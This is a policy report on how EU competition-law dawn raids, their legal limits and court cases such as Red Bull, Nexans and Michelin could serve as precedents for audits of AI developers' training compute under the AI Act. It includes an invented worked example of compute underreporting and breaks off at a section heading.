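# Unannounced on-site inspections in competition and financial regulation as precedents for AI compute audits

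## What a compute audit must establish and what inspectors can be allowed to do

Competition authorities, bank supervisors and tax authorities have long used on-site inspections of companies to check what they report about themselves. Competition authorities often arrive without notice, because a company that expects a visit has time to delete records. A compute audit would apply the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), with officials checking how much computation a developer used to train a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the model's training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

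Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and the developer normally supplies the figure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official online text as of 27 July 2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the developer's extra duties, which are to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

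A developer whose training compute comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids those extra duties, unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds. Developers near the threshold therefore have a reason to underreport their compute or omit a training run, which Erben and colleagues treat as the two main compliance concerns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026, but requesting a figure from a developer does not verify it.

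The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so an audit depends on which computation counts. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* names pre-training (the long first phase on a very large dataset), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells developers to count the computation behind non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. They may leave out evaluations, exploratory research and the recomputation that some training software does to save memory. The same chips perform both the countable and the exempt operations, so an inspector who measured everything a cluster did would get too high a number, and the developer could rightly object.

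### Two ways to calculate the figure

One method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of training tokens (the words or word fragments it processes during training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Erben and colleagues explain that running a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4.

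The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P must count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out the attention mechanism, which requires more computation as the text gets longer. The resulting error tends to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

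The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is their peak rate in FLOP/s, U is the utilization (the share of the peak rate that the run achieves) and L is the duration in seconds. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

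The manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak rate, which depends on the number format. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is about the rate for 16-bit numbers. The rate for 8-bit numbers is roughly double. Because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, an inspector who does not know the format could be wrong by a factor of two.

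Developers may use either method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues report gaps of up to a factor of two between the two methods where outsiders had to guess some of the inputs.

### An invented declaration

The following developer and all its figures are invented. It declares a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens:

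6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13.3 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

It also declares the hardware, 16,384 H100 chips at 40% utilization. (Meta used the same number of H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, so the cluster is a realistic size.) Together the chips perform

16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 6.48 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and at that rate 8 × 10^24 operations take about 1.23 million seconds, or 14.3 days. In truth the run lasted 30 days, which is 2.592 million seconds:

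(6.48 × 10^18) × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

With 100 billion parameters, that much computation corresponds to about 28 trillion tokens.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 13.3 trillion | about 28 trillion |
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 16,384 H100 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% |
| Duration | 14.3 days | 30 days |
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

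Nothing on the form looks wrong. Erben and colleagues propose comparing the two calculations to check for under-reporting, and would treat an implausible gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Here the calculations agree because the developer cut the tokens and the days in the same proportion. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing figures that all come from the provider cannot expose fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

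Honest error does not explain the difference either, because the true figure is 2.1 times the declared one, far outside the 30% margin. The margin matters in cases nearer the threshold, since 8 × 10^24 plus 30% is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over it. Utilization matters too. If the run really had lasted 14.3 days, 50% utilization instead of 40% would have brought it to 10^25. The developer could also have admitted to all 30 days and still arrived at 8 × 10^24 by claiming 19% utilization. That is just under the usual range, so an inspector might find it odd but be unable to call it false.

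### Four questions and the records that bear on them

Most of what an inspector has to find out follows from the hardware formula. Checking N means establishing which chips existed, and checking L means establishing how long they ran. H and U depend on what the chips ran, because the workload determines the number format, the utilization and whether the operations count at all. The inspector must also check whether the developer left any clusters or training runs out of the declaration, since the formula has no term for them.

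*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same division for states that check on each other. It separates verifying the accuracy of declared uses from detecting undeclared uses of known clusters and detecting clusters that nobody declared. It also argues that a rational cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. On this view, an audit that accounts for chips very well but is very poor at finding omitted runs is about as good as its work on omitted runs.

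An inspector will often arrive after the training run is over, when the chips are being used for something else. The inspector can count the chips, but 16,384 H100s look the same whether they trained a model for 14 days or for 30. The rest of the inspection therefore relies mostly on records and on what people remember.

A company's purchase orders, delivery notes and asset register (the list of equipment it keeps for its accounts) document its chips, and the vendor has a matching record of the sale. Inspectors can confirm the current register by counting the chips on site, but they need the purchase, delivery and other records to trace chips that have arrived or left since the run being audited.

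The most direct record of the duration is probably the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks and notes when each task started and stopped, but the developer controls it. Cloud invoices are better in this respect. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, list the hardware configuration and the hours of use among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing, and judge it highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter them. An invoice alone gives only an upper limit on a job's compute, because the customer may have run several jobs in that time or left chips idle. For example, thirty days of 16,384 H100s at the full peak rate would come to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with its own data center may have no cloud invoice, but it will have electricity meters, and Ansari rates facility power metering as usable now for coarse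 detection.

Routine records such as repair tickets may also help, because somebody who edits the scheduler log could easily forget to change them. Erben and colleagues mention that chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster would have had about 115 failures in 14.3 days and about 240 in 30 days.

Establishing what the chips ran is harder. The evidence includes scheduler entries, configuration files, utilization logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. A checkpoint normally has a date, and often a count of the training steps so far. Checkpoints also allow a test known as proof-of-learning, in which a verifier re-runs part of the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training runs, cites later work in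 which adversaries constructed logs that passed this test using fewer resources than honest training. This is a problem for audits because a developer hiding half a run needs a very similar forgery, a shorter history that ends in the same model. Power data may partly reduce the need to rely on the developer's own files. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could usually distinguish training from other work with a facility meter, although only in simulation.

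Logs for every chip become unwieldy on very large clusters, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept average utilization, average chip participation and total runtime instead. That seems reasonable for a yearly filing. But the hypothetical developer falsified its total runtime, so an inspector would want the underlying logs.

Omitted clusters and runs are the hardest problem, because there may be no file that identifies them. The inspector therefore has to check the company's complete asset register, its invoices from every cloud supplier, and its electricity accounts at every site. The compute total should include fine-tuning on a second cluster and the generation of private synthetic data. A developer can also split one run across several suppliers, which Heim and colleagues compare to bank customers splitting a large transaction so that no single part triggers a report.

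What staff know is relevant to all four questions, and perhaps most to this one. Engineers know which clusters they used and roughly for how long. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programs are relatively simple and have precedents, but consider it unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people are in on the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

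### The powers in plain words

An authority needs legal powers to obtain these records. The mildest is the power to ask the company in writing for documents or answers, which leaves the searching to the company. In the invented case, if the authority requested the scheduler log, the developer would choose which log to send.

Entering means going onto the premises, which for an AI developer may be an office, a data center or both. The two may be in different countries, since an estimated 75% or so of data centers are outside Europe (Erben et al.). Examining means reading records and looking at systems, with the officials deciding where to look. Questioning means asking staff for explanations, from "what is in this folder?" to a formal interview on the record. Officials may have some of these powers without the others. For example, they may have the right to read a company's books but not to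 interview the engineer who knows what the entries mean.

Copying a record leaves the original with the company, while seizing it takes the original away. For paper files, losing the original is largely an inconvenience. In a computing cluster, copying a log leaves the chips running, but seizing the storage that holds it could stop a training run or a service with many customers. A copy also protects the evidence against later editing, provided the officials can show that their version has not changed. Seizure makes sense mainly where the object is itself evidence, or where nobody can make a reliable copy on the spot.

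Officials can seal a room, cabinet or machine, usually with a special sticker that visibly shows if it has been opened. They can then leave for the night and check the seal in the morning. This works well for a filing cabinet, but it doesn't secure a log on a running cluster, because an administrator can access the log remotely without touching the sticker. Officials would have to restrict accounts or copy the log before leaving.

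An inspection is legally different from a criminal search, though the two can look alike. Officials inspect to find out whether a company follows a rule, and in routine supervision they don't need to suspect a breach. The usual penalties are fines or orders. Police search for evidence of a crime, which may lead to prison, and they normally need specific grounds and a judge's warrant. The distinction is not always clear, because some administrative fines are very heavy and the same conduct can break both administrative and criminal law.

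Lastly, a company's duty to submit is separate from the officials' power to use force. Under a duty to submit, a company that locks the door breaks the law and risks a penalty, but the officials may still need the police, a court order or both to break the lock. Where officials have only the duty to rely on, the size of the penalty matters a great deal, because a developer that expects to lose more by handing over the scheduler log than by paying the fine may well choose to pay. Even officials who can force their way into the server room still need someone on the staff to give them the password.

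## European Commission dawn raids: the powers and how a raid runs

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces EU competition law against companies directly. It investigates cartels and other agreements that restrict competition (prohibited by Article 101 of the EU treaty) and abuse of a dominant market position (prohibited by Article 102). Its investigative powers come from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (EUR-Lex, 2009). Under this regulation, companies must submit to dawn raids and risk a fine if they don't. If a company refuses to let the Commission's officials in, they have to call on the national authorities for help.

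### The powers in Regulation 1/2003

Article 18 covers written requests for information. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but it risks a fine if it sends a false or misleading reply. If the Commission issues the request as a formal decision, the company must answer completely by the deadline.

Employees can decline an interview under Article 19, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, and those who agree can talk to the Commission by phone or online. The regulation sets no fine for lying in these interviews.

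Dawn raids rest on Article 20. Officials who arrive with only a written authorization depend on the company's willingness to let them in. The company must submit if the Commission has adopted an inspection decision, the formal act that states the subject and purpose of the inspection, its starting date, the possible penalties and the right to challenge it in court. Before adopting one, the Commission needs some evidence of a suspected infringement, and it must consult the competition authority of the country concerned. Once inside, the officials may:

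- enter any premises, land or vehicle of the company
- examine business records on any medium
- take copies or extracts of those records
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires
- ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents related to the inspection, and record the answers

The list of powers does not include seizure. *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018), a European Commission paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), confirms that the Commission can only copy original documents, not seize them. Officials can keep a laptop or disk under their control during the visit but must return it when they leave.

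The Commission's power to ask for explanations partly makes up for the fact that interviews are voluntary. An engineer can decline to be interviewed, but a company under an inspection decision must give complete answers to questions about the subject of the raid. If an employee without authority to speak for the company gets something wrong, the Commission sets a deadline for correcting it. The fine for a false answer falls on the company, not the employee.

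Article 21 allows inspections of other places, including the homes of directors, managers and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that the home contains business records that could help prove a serious violation, and it always needs a national judge's approval first. Officials may enter the home and examine and copy the records, but they have no power under the regulation to seal anything or demand explanations there.

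If a company resists, the country concerned must give Commission officials the help they need, including the police where appropriate. National law may require a judge's approval for this help, and the Commission can apply for it as a precaution. The Commission can also ask a national competition authority to carry out the whole inspection under national law.

| Measure | Duty to cooperate | What the Commission can fine |
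|---|---|---|
| Simple request for information (Article 18) | None | False or misleading replies |
| Request by decision (Article 18) | Complete reply by the deadline | False, incomplete or late replies |
| Interview (Article 19) | None | Nothing |
| Inspection on written authorization (Article 20) | None to admit the officials | Incomplete records, false answers, broken seals |
| Inspection by decision (Article 20) | Company must submit | The same, plus refusal to submit or to answer fully |
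| Inspection of a home (Article 21) | Enforceable with a judge's approval and police help | Nothing |

### The raid on Red Bull

In early 2023 the Commission suspected the Austrian energy drink maker Red Bull of trying to keep rival drinks off the shelves, particularly those in units larger than 250 ml. The General Court of the European Union lists three suspicions in *Arrêt du Tribunal (sixième chambre)* (2025): that Red Bull had paid or rewarded shops and wholesalers for dropping these drinks, that it had run a campaign to disparage them, and that it had agreed with other members of a trade association to limit their sale.

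The Commission adopted its inspection decision on 8 March 2023. The decision ordered Red Bull and every company under its control to submit to inspection, and named premises in Fuschl am See, Paris and Amsterdam. Officials arrived at all three at about two in the afternoon on 20 March and stayed until 24 March.

A company's best chance to delete evidence is in the first minutes of a raid. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), which describes its current practice, a company may consult outside lawyers, but the inspectors do not have to wait for them to arrive. The inspectors can occupy offices of their choice at once and will accept only a short delay before they start examining records. They do not have to justify the decision ordering the inspection or explain its subject beyond what the decision states.

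Red Bull alleged that during the raid in Austria, officials refused to identify themselves at reception, and one of them hung up the phone when the head of reception tried to call security. It also alleged that it could reach an outside lawyer only after 45 minutes, and only on speakerphone with the officials listening. The Commission disputed this account, and the court never decided who was right.

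### Searching the computers

Most of the useful evidence in a modern raid is digital, although the Commission still searches paper files and sometimes finds important handwritten notes. Inspectors may search cloud services, servers, laptops, phones and backup tapes, as well as private devices found on the premises that staff use for work.

In its 2018 paper, the European Commission claims the right to see any information that the inspected company can access, wherever the server is and whoever owns it, and reports that nobody had challenged this in court. If an AI developer had an office in Europe and its cluster elsewhere, the same principle would let inspectors at the office examine the cluster's scheduler log, provided the inspected company had access to it, but they could not count the chips from there.

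To prevent deletion, inspectors can make the company temporarily block user accounts, disconnect running computers from the network and switch on "litigation hold", which stops a system from deleting records. They can also require staff to provide administrator access, remove drives and run specific commands, and can ask for log files showing how staff carried out these instructions. For a compute audit, these powers would probably be more useful than the power to seal rooms, because blocking an account also keeps out remote administrators. Inspectors could also have staff run a command that lists every job in the cluster's scheduler. Disconnecting a cluster during a training run, however, would cost the developer far more than disconnecting a laptop.

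The inspectors then make what the European Commission calls an authentic duplicate, a forensic copy of all or part of the data on the original medium. Their software can also recover deleted files that have not been overwritten. The inspectors choose which employees, period and file types to cover, copy the selected data to their own review system, and search it, mostly by keyword. An inspector looks at each promising hit and decides whether it is relevant.

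Company representatives may watch, but the Commission does not tell them the keywords, which it regards as a preliminary step. They can review the documents the inspectors have provisionally selected and object that a document falls outside the subject of the inspection or is a protected communication with a lawyer. The company receives a copy of everything that goes into the case file. Before leaving, the inspectors wipe their own equipment so thoroughly that no known technique could reconstruct the data.

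The Commission developed this method to find incriminating emails and documents, and it would only partly suit a compute audit. A keyword search could find a message about hiding a training run, but it would help less with a falsified scheduler log, which the inspector would have to check by adding up chips and hours and comparing the total with other records. Copying would also take longer. The Commission already mentions download speed as a practical problem, and each checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes if the weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. Logs are much smaller, so inspectors would probably copy those first.

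### Why the Commission may finish in Brussels

Inspectors normally spend less than a working week at a company. At the closing meeting in Austria on 24 March 2023, after five days on site, they told Red Bull that they would continue examining the data at the Commission's offices in Brussels, probably until the end of September. *Antitrust investigations* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the dates of this continued inspection as 14 to 20 June and 29 August to 29 September, which add up to 39 calendar days.

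The Commission can do this because of a case that began in 2009, when it raided Nexans, a French manufacturer of electric cables. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, inspectors discovered on the third day that someone had deleted an employee's hard drive after the raid began. They recovered some of the files and copied the whole drive, along with other documents. They gave one copy to Nexans' lawyers and took two to Brussels in sealed envelopes, which the Commission opened about a month later.

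The Commission eventually found that eleven cable producers had operated a cartel. It fined them €302 million in total, including €70.6 million for Nexans, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Nexans argued that the inspectors had no right to copy data before checking whether it was relevant, or to continue the examination somewhere else.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the appeal in July 2020 (case C-606/18 P). The official headnote, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment* by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes the issue as a "power to copy data without a prior examination". The Court reasoned that copying a drive to search it later is a step in examining it, and that the regulation does not limit the examination to the company's premises.

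The Court attached conditions to the move to Brussels, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission*. The move must not intrude on the company's rights more than an on-site inspection would. If it causes the company extra costs, the Commission may continue only if it agrees to refund them on a reasoned request.

In practice, the inspectors put the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and invite the company to attend the opening. Company representatives can also attend the review, and the Commission seals the room overnight. The Commission can instead leave the sealed envelope with the company and finish the search there during a later, announced visit. That visit doesn't need to be a surprise, because the company can't change the copied data without breaking the seal.

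This seems the most useful part of the procedure for anyone designing a compute audit. A few officials could not reconstruct a month-long training run from raw logs in a week, but they could secure the logs in that time and analyse them later. The drawback is that the authority holds a great deal of irrelevant and possibly confidential material for months. The company must also keep preserving evidence after the inspectors leave. Red Bull complained that the Commission had told it to stop staff deleting any data until the inspection was over, however long that took.

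### What the courts decided about Red Bull

Red Bull asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the inspection decision (case T-306/23). It argued, among other things, that the Commission already had plenty of information and could have requested the rest in writing. The court dismissed the case on 15 October 2025.

The General Court considered it very unlikely that Red Bull would have volunteered incriminating information in reply to a request for information. A company can be fined for an incomplete or false answer, but the fine for an infringement is much larger, so it may prefer to take the risk. The court added that an inspection power would be useless if the Commission could request only documents it could already identify precisely. The same reasoning applies quite well to a hidden training run, because the authority may not know that a log of it exists.

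Red Bull also alleged that officials had copied emails and other documents in bulk without sensible sorting, and that continuing the inspection in Brussels for at least six months was excessive. At the hearing it added that officials had taken and looked through many employees' phones without prior approval from the national authorities.

The court declined to rule on any of this. It assesses whether an inspection decision was lawful on the day the Commission adopted it, here 8 March 2023, so the decision would have stood even if officials had later continued the inspection disproportionately. The judgment is therefore good authority for choosing a raid over a written request, but it does not approve the way the Commission copied Red Bull's data. A company can raise such complaints when it appeals against the Commission's final decision, or claim damages if the case ends without one.

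In a separate dispute, Red Bull wanted the Commission to pay for both the usual Austrian lawyers it had brought to Brussels and a second firm it had hired there. The Commission refunded travel and accommodation but refused to cover the lawyers' fees, which came to about €300,000 according to Boyce (2026), in *Red Bull denied bid for compensation for legal fees*. The General Court sided with the Commission on 22 April 2026 (case T-682/24).

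According to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, the court's test requires that the cost exceed what the company would have paid if the inspection had continued at its own premises, and that the change of location be the only cause of the difference. Red Bull had used lawyers throughout the five days on site and would presumably have kept using them there, so their fees failed the test. The court did not rule out lawyers' fees in other cases, but Red Bull had never given the Commission the breakdown it asked for.

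Red Bull has appealed to the Court of Justice (case C-726/26 P, pending). It argues that the General Court compared the Brussels phase with the wrong hypothetical and effectively ruled out legal fees as a category instead of asking what the move had caused. EU Law Radar finds some merit in the second argument, particularly for the firm that Red Bull hired in Brussels. The missing breakdown may still be a problem for Red Bull.

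Red Bull also argues that the Commission should have to refund more if it continues an inspection for longer than necessary. If the Court agrees, the refund would restrain the Commission as well as compensate the company, though the current €300,000 is too small to restrain it much. The investigation into Red Bull's conduct continues separately.

### Fines for obstruction

The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its total turnover in the preceding business year if the company intentionally or negligently refuses to submit to an inspection, produces incomplete records, gives false answers or breaks a seal. Deleting records can also count as obstruction. If the company keeps refusing to submit, the Commission can add up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The maximum fine for breaking competition law itself is 10% of yearly turnover.

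For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, these limits work out as follows:

| Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Obstruction | €100 million |
| Each day of refusal | about €1.37 million |
| A full year of refusal | €500 million |
| Infringement of competition law | €1 billion |

A company with a great deal to hide could therefore lose less money by keeping inspectors out, even for a year, than by letting them find the evidence. Obstruction is still a gamble, because the police may get the inspectors in anyway, and the Commission can impose the larger fine as well as the fine for obstruction if it proves the infringement by other means.

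Fines have been well below the maximum. In 2006 inspectors stored documents overnight in a room at the German energy company E.ON and sealed the door. They found the seal broken the next morning, and in 2008 the Commission fined E.ON €38 million. Breaking the seal is itself the offense, so the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had removed a document. The EU courts upheld the fine.

In 2012 two Czech energy companies had to pay €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection. Mondaq reports that the case involved a failure to block an email account. This kind of obstruction doesn't require destroying anything, and an AI developer with hundreds of administrator accounts could easily commit it by accident.

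During a raid in 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), a US maker of scents and flavorings, deliberately deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million in 2024, about 0.15% of its turnover, after halving the fine because the company helped to recover the messages. The fine for one employee's actions gives companies a strong reason to instruct their staff quickly when inspectors arrive. But if the messages had proved a cartel and had been lost for good, IFF could have avoided a larger fine through the deletion.

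### The planned revision and the data center raids

In July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on updating the regulation. One option is a preservation order, which would oblige a company to keep certain records. At present a company's duty to take special care of evidence begins only when the inspectors hand over the inspection decision, so an authority that wants to protect records has to carry out a raid first. For compute audits, a preservation order could matter more than the raid, since a developer may routinely delete old logs and checkpoints to save space.

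Another option would stop tying inspections to premises. The current rules are designed for cases where officials enter a building and find the records, or a device that gives access to them, inside. They work less well for companies whose staff work from home, because the Commission needs a judge's approval to search a home. The consultation also raised compulsory interviews, which would let the Commission question people without their consent. Under Article 19, an engineer who worked on a misreported training run can refuse an interview, even though that engineer could be the quickest source of the truth.

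These remain options. The Commission was expected to present a draft in the first half of 2027, and the EU's governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree on it.

In November 2024 the Commission raided several companies that build data centers because it suspected them of no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to hire each other's staff. Even if inspectors had found records of a training run, the Commission could not have used them to check a developer's compute figure, because Article 28 of the regulation allows it to use information from an inspection only for the purpose for which it was collected.

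## How EU courts limit Commission raids

A company that believes the Commission had no right to raid it can ask the EU courts to annul the inspection decision. Companies usually lose these cases, but the courts have used them to set limits on raids. The French tire maker Michelin won part of its case in July 2025 (T-188/24), and the General Court's judgment is a good guide to how much evidence the Commission needs before a raid.

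Before a raid, the Commission must hold "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning information that gives it good reason to suspect an infringement, which is much less than proof. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its summary of the Michelin case that the evidence may have more than one interpretation, as long as the Commission's is plausible. The judges look at all the evidence together, so several weak signs may be enough.

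### The search through Michelin's earnings calls

The Commission had received no complaint or tip-off about Michelin. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the Commission searched for certain pairs of words in several hundred thousand transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss results with investors and analysts. Nearly 100 pairs concerned strategic business decisions, and more than 400 others could show that a manager was talking about what competitors were doing or would do next. The big tire makers' calls ranked in the top five or ten of the collection.

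According to Slaughter and May, officials then read the tire makers' calls themselves, including some that the software had not flagged. They noted phrases such as "we want to send a signal" and suspected that managers were using the calls to tell competitors about their future prices. Manufacturers that listen to each other's calls could raise prices together without meeting. The timing of the remarks also looked suspicious. According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking* (2025), a summary of the judgment, managers often talked about raising prices when raw material and energy costs were rising, and spoke against cutting prices when those costs were falling.

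The Commission adopted its inspection decision on 10 January 2024 and raided Michelin and several other tire makers on 30 January. At Michelin, officials collected laptops, phones, tablets and storage devices, copied their contents and questioned several people.

### What the court accepted and what it rejected

Michelin argued that the Commission had picked the tire industry arbitrarily. It also argued that its managers had only answered analysts' questions, as managers of a listed company must. The General Court rejected both arguments. It considered the word search sensible, particularly because officials had then read the remarks in context. Michelin may well have had an innocent explanation for the remarks, but Ashurst's *General Court* notes that such explanations only become relevant if the Commission later decides to penalize the company.

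The court also accepted that a surprise visit was necessary. Michelin could have deleted internal drafts and discussions about what to say on the calls, even though nobody could delete the suspicious public statements. Those drafts and discussions would show whether the managers meant to signal anything.

The court annulled the inspection decision for an earlier period, some years before the main one, in which the Commission suspected that the tire makers had also coordinated prices. The Commission had searched the calls from those years in the same way and acknowledged at the hearing that it had found no suspicious statements. It relied instead on later calls in which managers recalled how they had dealt with raw material costs. The court found that these recollections gave competitors no information about future prices, so they could not support a suspicion of signaling.

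The published judgment leaves out the dates, but European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) puts the cut-off at 16 January 2019. It reports that the Commission cannot use seized evidence about the period before that date. The Commission can still use the rest. Michelin had asked the court to annul the inspection and order the return of every document, according to the notice of its application on EUR-Lex, but the court accepted only its challenge to the earlier period. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025) reported that Michelin did not intend to appeal.

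The fragrance maker Symrise had lost a similar challenge outright a few months earlier (case T-263/23). The Commission's evidence against Symrise included a report compiled from open sources, so in both cases the court let the Commission base its suspicions partly on public material.

### Subject, purpose and the ban on fishing expeditions

The Commission's evidence also limits what inspectors may look for. They may search only for documents that fall within the subject and purpose stated in the inspection decision, and the Commission may not describe that subject more broadly than its evidence justifies. Otherwise it could use a well-founded suspicion about one thing as a pretext to look through everything else, which lawyers call a fishing expedition.

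The Commission still has a good deal of freedom in how it words an inspection decision. It doesn't have to define the market precisely, name the exact legal offense, state when the infringement took place or reveal its evidence. Michelin complained that expressions such as "and/or", "including" and "at least" made the decision too vague, but the court thought the company could understand what the Commission suspected. Leaving out the dates probably would not have prevented Michelin's partial victory, because the judges would still have compared the scope of the decision with the evidence behind it.

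The leading case on evidence unrelated to an inspection's subject is Deutsche Bahn (C-583/13 P). In March 2011 the Commission raided the German railway company because it suspected the company of giving its subsidiaries preferential discounts on electricity for trains. According to Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition*, the Commission had told its officials before the raid about an unrelated complaint against the company. The officials took documents that fell outside the subject of the inspection, and the Commission then relied partly on those documents to order two more inspections.

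In June 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering two follow-up inspections of Deutsche Bahn. Inspectors who find evidence of another infringement by accident may use it to open a new investigation. But the Commission's officials had arrived for the first inspection knowing what else to look for, and the court held that this made that search unlawful.

Suppose a compute authority bound by the same rule had good evidence that a developer had underreported the compute for one model, and had also heard a rumor about a secret second model. The authority could not brief its inspectors on the rumor in the hope that they would find something. To search for the second model, it would need enough evidence to include that model in the inspection decision.

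### Recording the interviews behind a suspicion

The Commission can also lose good evidence by collecting it carelessly. In February 2017 it raided Les Mousquetaires, the group behind the French supermarket chain Intermarché, mainly because of what suppliers had told it in interviews. Officials had kept internal notes of these interviews but not recorded them as the EU's procedural rules require.

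The Commission argued that the duty to record interviews applied only once it had formally opened an investigation. The Court of Justice disagreed in March 2023 (case C-682/20 P). It disregarded the interviews, found that too little evidence remained to justify the raid, and annulled the inspection decision.

This matters for compute audits because the best evidence of a hidden training run may come from a single engineer. If an official takes the engineer's call and makes only rough notes, the authority could lose the whole inspection. But an engineer who fears losing their job may not want a proper record of the call.

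### Admissions and lawyers' advice

Inspectors can require a company to explain facts and documents, but the company may refuse to answer a question if the answer would amount to admitting an infringement. The Court of Justice set this limit in 1989 in Orkem (case 374/87), which concerned questions that the Commission had put to a French chemicals company. A company must still provide facts and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement.

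Most questions about training compute are factual. An inspector could ask how many H100s the developer had in June, or which jobs ran on a particular cluster. The developer could refuse to answer "Why did you leave half the run out of your declaration?" because the question presupposes the offense. It is harder to classify "What was the true total?", because any number other than the declared one would come close to a confession. The inspector could avoid the problem by asking separately for the chips, number format, utilization and duration, then calculating the total.

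Legal professional privilege protects certain communications between a lawyer and a client from inspection. In EU competition law, it covers only advice that is connected with the client's rights of defense and comes from an independent lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the company and the inspectors disagree during a raid about whether a document is privileged, the inspectors can put a copy in a sealed envelope until the dispute is resolved.

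In-house lawyers don't count as independent for the purposes of legal privilege. The Commission raided the chemicals group Akzo Nobel in Britain in 2003 and copied two emails between a manager and one of the group's own lawyers, a member of the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that privilege did not cover the emails (case C-550/07 P). It reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends financially on the employer and so can't be as independent as an outside lawyer, whatever the bar's rules require.

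The US chipmaker Broadcom is challenging a Commission order to hand over legal documents that were produced outside the EU and are protected by US law (case T-280/26). The Commission is investigating how Broadcom licenses the software of VMware, which it bought in 2023. In May 2026, Broadcom asked the General Court to suspend the order until the main case was over, but the court refused on 3 August (Foo, *Broadcom loses court bid to suspend EU antitrust request*, Reuters).

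The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) summarizes the court's reasons for refusing Broadcom a suspension. The Commission may demand documents stored abroad from companies that do business in the EU, and advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged under EU law even if it is privileged in another country. Broadcom also failed to show that it would lose its privilege in the US, because under US law a company does not waive privilege by handing documents to a foreign regulator under compulsion. The court also worried that a suspension would encourage other companies to sue as a delaying tactic.

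The refusal does not decide the main case, which is still pending. The Association of Corporate Counsel is to intervene in that case. Its president, quoted in Law Society of Ireland's *GCs to defend legal privilege before CJEU* (2026), says the number of EU countries recognizing in-house privilege has more than doubled in 15 years. That could help Broadcom, because the judges in Akzo Nobel relied partly on the absence of a clear trend among member states.

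A similar question would arise with American AI developers. A developer's in-house lawyers may well decide which training runs count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and their emails could show whether the developer omitted a run deliberately or because of an honest reading of the rules. Inspectors could read these emails under the Akzo Nobel rule, although a developer that knew the rule would probably seek sensitive advice from an outside European law firm.

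### Private messages on work phones

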